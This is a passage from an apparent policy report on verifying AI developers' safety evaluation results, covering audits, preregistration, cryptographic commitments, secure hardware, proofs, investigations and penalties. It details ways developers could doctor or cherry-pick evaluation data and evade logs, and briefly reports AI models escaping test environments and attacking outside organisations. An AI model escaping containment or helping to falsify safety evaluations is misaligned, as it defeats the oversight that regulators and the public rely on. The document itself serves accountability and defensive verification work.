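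A regulator that takes a year to begin its re-run may be unable to reproduce an honest result or disprove a false one. The remedy is to require the developer to keep the exact version it tested, together with its settings and supporting software, for as long as it must keep the records. The settings should include the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns of output from checks that use the same seed. With the seed, the regulator can compare individual answers far more closely, although small numerical differences between machines may still change a few words.

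### Four levels of assurance

Re-running tests is one part of a wider audit, and how much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
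| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

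They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research.

An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests but takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, auditors re-run a sample of the developer's internal evaluations and check that the model they examine matches the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues expect this to reveal "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results", but not long-running concealment. AAL-2 auditors assume the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

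The distinction is sensible, though it doesn't exactly match the one between selection and alteration. The developer that changed 25 refusals committed fraud, but of an unsophisticated kind that re-running 200 prompts would probably expose. Selection is often harder to find by re-running, because every reported score may be reproducible. The AAL-2 auditor would have to find the unreported runs in the test logs or hear about them from staff, and a developer that deleted those logs could still escape detection.

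### Audits carried out by late 2026

Outside evaluators' access grew quickly during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

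METR published two results of this access in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with access to the company's data could therefore publish a less flattering judgement.

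The second result has a serious limitation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred, but readers cannot check the reasoning. METR was also assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether the scores in a submission were genuine, so the assessment provides little evidence about how well an AAL-2 audit would catch doctored data.

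More companies have promised audits than have completed them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. Krywko adds that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves, so two companies could keep the promise with very different amounts of scrutiny.

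### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A full record of a biological-weapons evaluation might help someone build a weapon, and details of training methods or computing power are valuable to competitors. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. It says it would rather show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

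Critics worry about who decides what to redact. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A regulator can reduce the problem by receiving the unredacted report, even if the public sees only a redacted version.

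Brundage and colleagues describe ways to protect a company's secrets during an audit. Auditors can use company-controlled computers on the company's premises, or work in separate teams that each see only part of the material. The regulator also has to keep its new test items secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them. Secure computing environments could hide the model from the auditor and the items from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

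Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, though a small developer might not be able to afford it. Repeating a few hundred refusal prompts costs very little. Hacking tasks that run for days and tests that specialist biologists must grade cost far more, so a regulator may be able to afford to repeat only a small sample of them. The developer should not learn which items are in that sample until it has handed over its records for every item.

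## Commitments made before the results are known

Re-running an evaluation can show that a score is wrong, but not when the developer chose the items, settings or scoring rule. The developer can show the timing by making a commitment, which means recording those choices before it has any results, in a form it can't later change unnoticed. The simplest commitment is a dated document filed with the regulator. Others use cryptography so that the regulator doesn't have to trust the developer's own files.

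### What an evaluation plan has to fix

A plan for the hacking test might contain these entries.

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Items | 200 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 400 |
| Model version | The version that goes on sale, and its helpful-only twin |
| Elicitation | Five attempts per task, with a command line and a browser |
| Runs | Three, all reported, with the average as the main result |
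| Scoring | Solved if any attempt succeeds; cheated attempts count as failures, with the other totals also reported |
| Exclusions | Only tasks that two reviewers call broken without seeing the scores |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards at 20% or above |

The plan's entries have to be specific. If the plan only commits the developer to "appropriate elicitation", the developer can still choose between one attempt and five after seeing both scores, which were 20% and 67% in the earlier example.

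Honest developers will sometimes need to change a plan. The registry should keep every earlier version, and each amendment should include its date, the reason for it and whether anyone had seen results by then. In the earlier example, the developer dropped 30 ambiguous tasks after the test, which lowered the score from 20% to 12.9%. With a registered plan, the developer could still drop them but would have to file an amendment marked "after results" and report both scores.

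### What registration achieved in medicine

Leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Kaplan and Irvin suggested that declaring outcomes in advance contributed to the fall, but medical care also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

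Many researchers evaded or ignored the rules. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had a clear main outcome registered before the trial ended. Of those that did, 31% reported a different main outcome in the journal. COMPare later found undeclared changes in most of the trials it checked. American law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had done so on time. A registry does little good unless someone compares its entries with the reported results and penalises discrepancies and missing results.

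It is also easier to cheat on registration in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and often takes years, so a company can hardly run one in secret and then register it as new. An AI developer can run 500 prompts in minutes, look at the score, and then file a plan for the same test.

AI developers have barely begun to preregister evaluations. The STREAM reporting checklist calls for developers to say whether they registered in advance the results that would overturn their conclusions. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified such results, so there was nothing concrete to register. The checklist also calls for predictions of near-term performance, which a regulator could later check.

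### How a hash fixes a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

A developer can commit to a set of prompts by publishing its hash. When it later hands over the prompts, the regulator hashes them and checks that the result matches the published hash. To cheat, the developer would need two different sets with the same hash. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

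A hash doesn't hide something that is easy to guess. If a developer published the hash of a score between 0.0% and 100.0%, anyone could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and later reveals the number along with the file.

### Drawing the sample after the commitment

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 harmful prompts and the regulator wants results on 200 of them. The two can proceed as follows.

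1. The developer adds a different random number to each prompt and hashes each one. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.
2. The developer sends the regulator the final code, the number of prompts, and hashes of the model's weights, the settings and the scoring rule. The regulator publishes all of these with the date.
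3. The developer and the regulator each choose a secret random number and publish its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and add them together. Neither could have predicted or controlled the total.
4. A published program uses the total to pick 200 prompts.
5. The developer runs those prompts and hands over the prompts, their random numbers, the outputs and the scores.
6. The regulator hashes each prompt and combines it with ten other codes from the tree. If the result matches the final code from the first step, the prompt was in the pool.

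If the developer swaps a hard prompt for an easy one after the draw, the codes will not match. If it refuses to reveal its number in the third step because it dislikes the likely sample, the regulator should treat the audit as failed. Outsiders can confirm that the draw was fair without seeing any prompts, but only people with access to the prompts can check them.

The random numbers must come after the commitment, and the developer must not control their total. Suppose the model fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, so a random draw of 200 contains 20 failures on average. If the program took its random number from the hash of the pool, the developer could reorder the prompts before committing, get a new hash and see which 200 the program would pick. The best of 1,000 such tries would typically contain only 9 failures.

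This protocol proves that the 200 prompts were in the pool on the day of the commitment and were selected at random. It does not prove that the committed model produced the outputs, because the developer could publish the hash of one model and run another.

### Logs that reveal deletions

A developer can also keep a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Changing or removing an old entry changes every later hash, so a regulator that receives the latest hash each day would notice. The developer signs each entry with a secret key, so it cannot later deny having written the entry. Browser makers rely on similar public logs to catch forged website certificates.

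The testing software should log one entry when an evaluation run starts and another when it ends. The regulator can then compare the number of runs started with the number of scores submitted. If the software logs only the end of each run, the developer can stop a run that is going badly without leaving a record.

A signed log proves that nobody has changed or deleted its entries since the regulator received the hash. The entries may still be false, and a run on a computer without the logging software leaves no entry.

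### Hardware that attests to a run

Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The chip can sign a statement that lists the hashes of the software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves and these signed statements to link a benchmark score to a particular model.

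In one design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the dataset. The auditor loads both into an enclave and the developer loads its model, all encrypted, so neither can see what the other loaded. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the code and the data. The signed statement then goes into a public log. When the developer later serves the model from an enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the one in the log, so users can confirm that they are talking to the model that was tested.

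If the hardware is sound, the statement proves that this code, run on this model and this dataset, produced this score. The guarantee depends on the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which one to trust. But the model or the test items could leak from any of the additional enclaves.

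The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. This version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU. The difference came partly from the compression and partly from a shorter limit on text length. On a hazard test, a drop of that size would make the model look safer, so a regulator should not accept a compressed model's score without knowing how much the compression lowers it.

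By the paper's prices, the enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and a GPU costs $0.12, a ratio of 48. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. A refusal test with 500 replies of 600 tokens each would cost about $17 and take 45 hours in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, though when they wrote, this technology could not spread a model across several GPUs, as the largest models require.

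### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores.

The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and translates every step of the model's calculation into equations. It runs the test as usual, then produces a proof for each answer, showing that weights with that hash satisfy the equations for that prompt and answer. Anyone can check each proof in seconds without seeing the weights. The developer can bundle the proofs with the answers, or produce one more proof that reveals only the overall score.

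The second option protects the developer better but leaves the regulator with less to examine. In an earlier example, a model scored 10.5% overall but 60% on the tasks that mattered most. The developer could give a valid proof of the 10.5% without disclosing the 60%.

South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds to prove that one token came from a language model with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving 500 one-word answers would take 16 days on one machine. Researchers have since produced such proofs for far larger models.

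| System | Largest language model reported | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion model |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

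The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a check that takes much less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a sampled path through the model. A single check can miss a false step outside that path, and it reveals some of the model's weights.

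Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model. The time in the table comes from *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing method and reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

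Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that, by default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. In a refusal test, a developer could therefore take a reply that begins with a warning and then gives the harmful instructions, submit only the warning, and still have a valid proof.

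Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the point where the model stops. At his price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proofs for 500 prompts would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one GPU. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. It also requires the developer to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For one 32-billion-parameter model, that version chose the same next token as the standard version 86% of the time.

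Cost is therefore no longer a decisive objection to proofs for short question-and-answer tests on mid-sized models. Proving a model's run on a long hacking task is much harder. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and none of these proofs covers the simulated computer the model is trying to break into. Scoring also needs its own proof, unless the regulator scores the outputs itself. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, describes proofs that keep pace with a frontier model as it runs as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

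### A valid proof on a badly chosen set

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 harmful prompts and finds that its model answers 100 of them. It deletes 60 of the prompts the model answered, commits to the remaining 940 and invites the regulator to draw 200. The regulator finds eight or nine failures, a rate of about 4.3%, when the rate on the original prompts was 10%. Every hash would match, secure hardware would attest to the run, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the score. This evidence would be genuine, but it would not reveal the deletion, because the developer deleted the prompts before making the commitment.

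South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They accept that a score on a secret dataset, for which the developer publishes only a hash, means nothing on its own, and they suggest adding proofs of facts about the dataset. For example, a developer could prove that 12% of its secret prompts carry the label "poisons", but someone would still have to read the prompts to know whether they were easy.

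A developer can discard runs in the same way. It could run a hazard test ten times on attested hardware, submit the signed statement for the lowest score and delete the other nine. Requiring every attested run to appear in a public log would stop that. But the developer could still try random seeds on an ordinary computer, find one that gives a low score and use it for the attested run.

In Sable, the seed comes partly from the person requesting the answer. If the regulator supplies the seed after the developer has committed to everything else, the developer can no longer use practice runs to pick a lucky one. It can still use them to pick items, settings or a model version that reliably produces a low score.

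The choice of items is safer in the design by Schnabl and colleagues because the auditor and the regulator choose the dataset and the developer never sees it. That protection comes from who chooses the items. The hardware only keeps them secret, and it would also attest to a run on items the developer had picked.

### Would logging all computation close the gap?

To detect discarded runs, a regulator could demand a record of everything the developer's computers do. Brundage and colleagues include hardware checks in their highest assurance level, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026.

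Recording only the total amount of computation would do very little to expose secret test runs. Suppose a refusal test occupies eight chips for ten minutes, and the developer has 10,000 chips. The test uses 80 of the 14.4 million chip-minutes available each day. Even if the regulator could account for 99.9% of the day's computation, the developer could use the remaining 0.1% to run the test 180 times in secret.

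The log would also have to contain the inputs so that a regulator could search it for earlier runs of the committed prompts. But those inputs would include customers' conversations and the developer's research secrets. Storing only hashes of the inputs would protect both, though a developer could evade the search by adding one space to each prompt, which would change every hash. The regulator would therefore need a trusted program that reads the full text inside the developer's systems, looks for near-copies and reports only the matches.

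That program could still miss a run, because anyone with a copy of the weights can rent computers that the log does not cover, and running a few hundred prompts takes little computing power. It would also find many innocent matches, since staff try out test prompts while fixing bugs and users send similar requests. A registered plan would help identify the suspicious matches, because a run of all 1,000 prompts the day before the developer filed the plan would be hard to explain as bug fixing.

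Even with a perfect log of every run of the new model, the regulator could miss items selected using the previous model's results. Say the previous model failed on 150 of the 1,000 prompts, including 70 of the 100 that the new model would fail on. If the developer drops all 150 before running the new model, 850 prompts and 30 failures remain, a rate of 3.5%, and the log contains no discarded run. To detect this, the regulator would have to obtain the previous model's test items and results, and check whether the prompts missing from the new pool were mostly ones that model had failed.

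## From a suspicious pattern to a finding

A submission that fails one of these checks may still be honest. How likely that is depends on the check and on the share of all submissions that contain doctored data (the base rate).

### Why one failed check is weak evidence

Suppose 2% of submissions contain doctored data, and a check flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it flags 16 of the 20 doctored ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 16 of the 65 flagged submissions, about 25%, contain doctored data.

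Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in odds:

odds after a failed check = odds before × (chance of failing if doctored ÷ chance of failing if honest)

The odds before the check are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The failed check multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which gives 16 to 49. If the submission fails a second, independent check with the same error rates, the odds become 256 to 49, a probability of 84%. If it passes the second check, the probability falls to about 6%.

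Nobody knows the real base rate for AI submissions, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of submissions with doctored data | Probability after one failed check | Probability after two independent failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 56% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

Even at an 84% probability of dishonesty, about one accused developer in six would be honest. The 5% false-alarm rate is also too low, because it usually counts only failures due to chance. Harder items, software bugs and changed settings also make honest submissions fail. If those causes raise the rate to 15%, the probability of dishonesty after one failed check is only about 10%.

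### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the odds twice is correct only if an honest submission that fails the first check is no more likely than other honest ones to fail the second, and the same is true of doctored submissions. Checks on the same data rarely meet this condition. If an honest developer's writers prefer short, blunt prompts, a length comparison, a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test and a classifier may all flag the submission for that one reason. A single logging bug can produce duplicate outputs, wrong token counts and impossible run times.

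Suppose that 60% of the honest submissions that fail the first check also fail the second, and that 90% of the doctored ones do too. About 29 honest and 14 doctored submissions then fail both checks, so a submission that fails both has a 33% chance of being doctored. If the checks were independent, the chance would be 84%.

Correlated baseline measurements cause the same problem in clinical trials. Proschan and Shaw point out that an investigation can supply the data needed to estimate the correlations and repeat the test more accurately.

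An AI regulator could also run some evaluations itself, apply its checks to the results and count how often honest data fail several checks at once. It should look for a second check that uses different evidence from the first. Two text comparisons against the same reference sample can both fail for many innocent reasons, but few innocent reasons would explain both an impossible total in a table and a failed re-run.

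### Unreliable data and misconduct

Research integrity investigators ask separately whether the data are reliable and whether someone behaved dishonestly. They can often answer the first question from a published table, but not the second. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* describes a trial with 43 participants whose table listed 9 smokers and 38 non-smokers. Those figures cannot all be right, but the cause could be a typing error, a mistake by the surveyors who copied the table, or invented data. The paper argues that the cause "matters little" to readers, who mainly need to know whether the publication is reliable.

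A regulator has good reason to act on an unreliable score without proving intent, since a wrong score misleads it whatever the cause. The developer also holds the records and can often clear up an honest mistake in days, while proving intent might take years. In the earlier example, setting aside all 65 flagged scores until someone repeated the tests would inconvenience 49 honest developers, whereas fining all 65 developers would punish those 49 for misconduct they didn't commit.

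One objection to setting a score aside without alleging misconduct is that doing so can still be a severe penalty. The company may lose a month of sales, and the public may assume that it cheated. A regulator could also abuse the power by calling evidence unreliable whenever it disliked a product. And if the regulator never looks beyond the bad score, a dishonest developer can submit a better one and keep the regulator's trust in its other submissions.

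These objections justify limits on the power, such as written reasons, a quick retest and a right of appeal, but they do not justify relying on a score that the regulator has good reason to think is wrong. A fine, however, should depend on what the developer did and knew.

### The steps of an investigation

Since most flagged submissions are likely to be honest, the regulator should begin with the easiest and least intrusive step. With 30 submissions a year and the error rates above, it would flag about two, so it could query every one.

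At each step the regulator tries to distinguish honest error from motivated choice and fraud. In a motivated choice, staff settle debatable questions in whichever way improves the result, perhaps without noticing. In fraud, someone knowingly misleads the regulator.

| Step | Points to error | Points to motivated choice | Points to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The explanation fits all the figures, and the correction may make the model look worse | The reason is defensible, but the developer applied it only where it helped | The explanation changes or contradicts earlier documents |
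| Item-level records | Mistakes go in both directions or come from one faulty script | Records are accurate, but the exclusions are mostly bad results | Someone edited outputs or scores after the run |
| Re-run | The faulty script produces the same mistake again | Reported items give the same scores, but omitted ones give worse scores | Recorded refusals become harmful answers under the same settings |
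| Interviews | Separate accounts agree, and staff can show how the mistake happened | Staff saw the scores before deciding what to exclude | Staff describe an instruction to change or hide records |
| Inspection | Version history shows that the bug existed before the results | Logs contain unreported runs, and messages discuss which to use | Original files differ from the submission, or someone deleted them after the query |

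In an earlier example, a developer reported a total refusal rate of 95.7% although its own categories gave 94.2%, apparently because eight failures were missing from the total. Suppose the developer says, when asked, that those eight tests crashed. Eight matching error messages in the records would support this. But if the developer kept other crashed tests in the total and counted them as refusals, it excluded crashes selectively. If the eight records contain complete harmful answers, the explanation is false, though the person who gave it may have believed it.

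Re-running the eight prompts would show whether the model answers them, but not why they were missing. To find out why, the regulator should interview whoever calculated the total, separately from that person's manager. The spreadsheet's history might then show whether someone wrote the exclusion rule before or after seeing the 94.2%.

Starting with a query warns a dishonest developer, who could then alter or delete records. The regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a hash of every record with the original submission and by ordering the developer to preserve its files before asking anything specific.

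EU law covers the first three steps. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 91* allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before the Commission formally requests documents or information. A formal request must state the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. Neither article provides for interviews or searches of a company's premises, so the Commission may need the developer's cooperation for those steps.

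The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make the re-run much stronger. They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request the model's weights and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to recognise the regulator's prompts or train on them.

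Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. This access could let independent statisticians check the regulator's reference sample without giving the developer the items. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a normal limit of ten years in total. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

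### What whistle-blowers add

Some distortions, such as a rerun with a hidden instruction to refuse, leave records that pass every check. An employee who helped with the rerun could reveal it in one sentence. Employees may also know that a developer ran a test ten times or chose the new model's test items based on the previous model's failures.

A whistle-blower's report is valuable partly because the things that cause statistical false alarms do not usually cause false reports. For example, an unusual set of prompts can make honest data fail three text comparisons, but it will not lead an employee to describe deleted runs. The employee may still be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the most useful reports name a file, date or message that the regulator can check. A lack of reports from staff is much weaker evidence, because few people may know about the distortion and those who do may be afraid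 to report it.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law, as reproduced in AGORA, also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

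According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed contractors from these protections, which matters for evaluations if outside workers write prompts or grade outputs. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism is fair, although SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees.

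New York's RAISE Act has no whistle-blower protections of its own, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Union's general whistle-blower directive to reports of violations.

### Penalties for false submissions

The maximum fines differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who acts | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
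| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU fines in the European Commission's *Article 101* cover "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" matters because a developer can mislead by choosing which results to report, without stating anything false. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but does not have to prove fraud. However, the clause appears alongside the duty to answer formal requests, so a developer might argue that it does not cover a Model Report sent without such a request. The Commission could avoid that dispute by formally requesting the most important figures again.

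SB 53 bans false or misleading statements unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless developer could still be liable. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York similarly cut its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) gives the current amounts and rules out private lawsuits for violations of the Act.

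The most prominent enforcement efforts of 2026 concern AI agents that attacked other organisations, not doctored evaluations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

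Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that those requests, sent by October, addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office reportedly sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts question whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. The research exemption would be a weaker defence for a developer accused of doctoring evidence about a model already on the market.

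California has gone further, suing OpenAI in mid-November. The state had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the central allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. These are still allegations, but the state went from announcing an investigation to suing in about three months.

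### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the company, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating.

Suppose a doctored hazard score lets a developer release a model three months early and earn an extra $50 million. The regulator's checks flag 80% of doctored submissions, but it can prove a violation in only a quarter of those cases, so p, the chance of proving a violation, is 20%. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed $250 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of $600 million and an expected fine of up to $120 million, which is more than it would gain. With $2 billion in turnover, the maximum is $60 million and the expected fine is at most $12 million, so the developer would still profit from cheating. California's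 $1 million penalty for a single violation would not deter either company even if detection were certain.

Besides being fined, a company that is caught may lose customers or have to withdraw the model. A higher chance of detection also deters doctoring. If 20 employees know about the doctoring and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If every report led to a penalty, a penalty of about $78 million would be enough to deter the company. Protecting whistle-blowers may therefore be easier than raising fines, and it puts less pressure on honest developers.

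Heavy penalties can also discourage honest testing. Suppose an optional test has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, and 2% of false alarms end in a wrongful fine of $250 million. The expected fine is then $250,000 per test, or $5 million for 20 tests. A developer could reduce that cost by running fewer tests, but it would then learn less about its model.

Readers had a similar argument in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. One objected that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that this would be a serious problem if the law only banned misleading statements, but that it probably also requires companies to disclose a fair amount of detail. The first reader answered that companies don't have to speak in interviews and blog posts, so they still have a reason to keep quiet there.

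Each is right about a different kind of speech, and the same distinction applies to tests. Penalties for false reports are unlikely to reduce legally required tests if the law also penalizes skipping them. They could reduce voluntary exploratory tests, which may be the ones that reveal a new danger. A regulator can limit this by never fining a developer for a bad score and by reducing or waiving fines for mistakes the developer reports itself. The leniency for self-reported mistakes should end once the regulator sends its first query. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could submit a flattering score and correct it only if asked.
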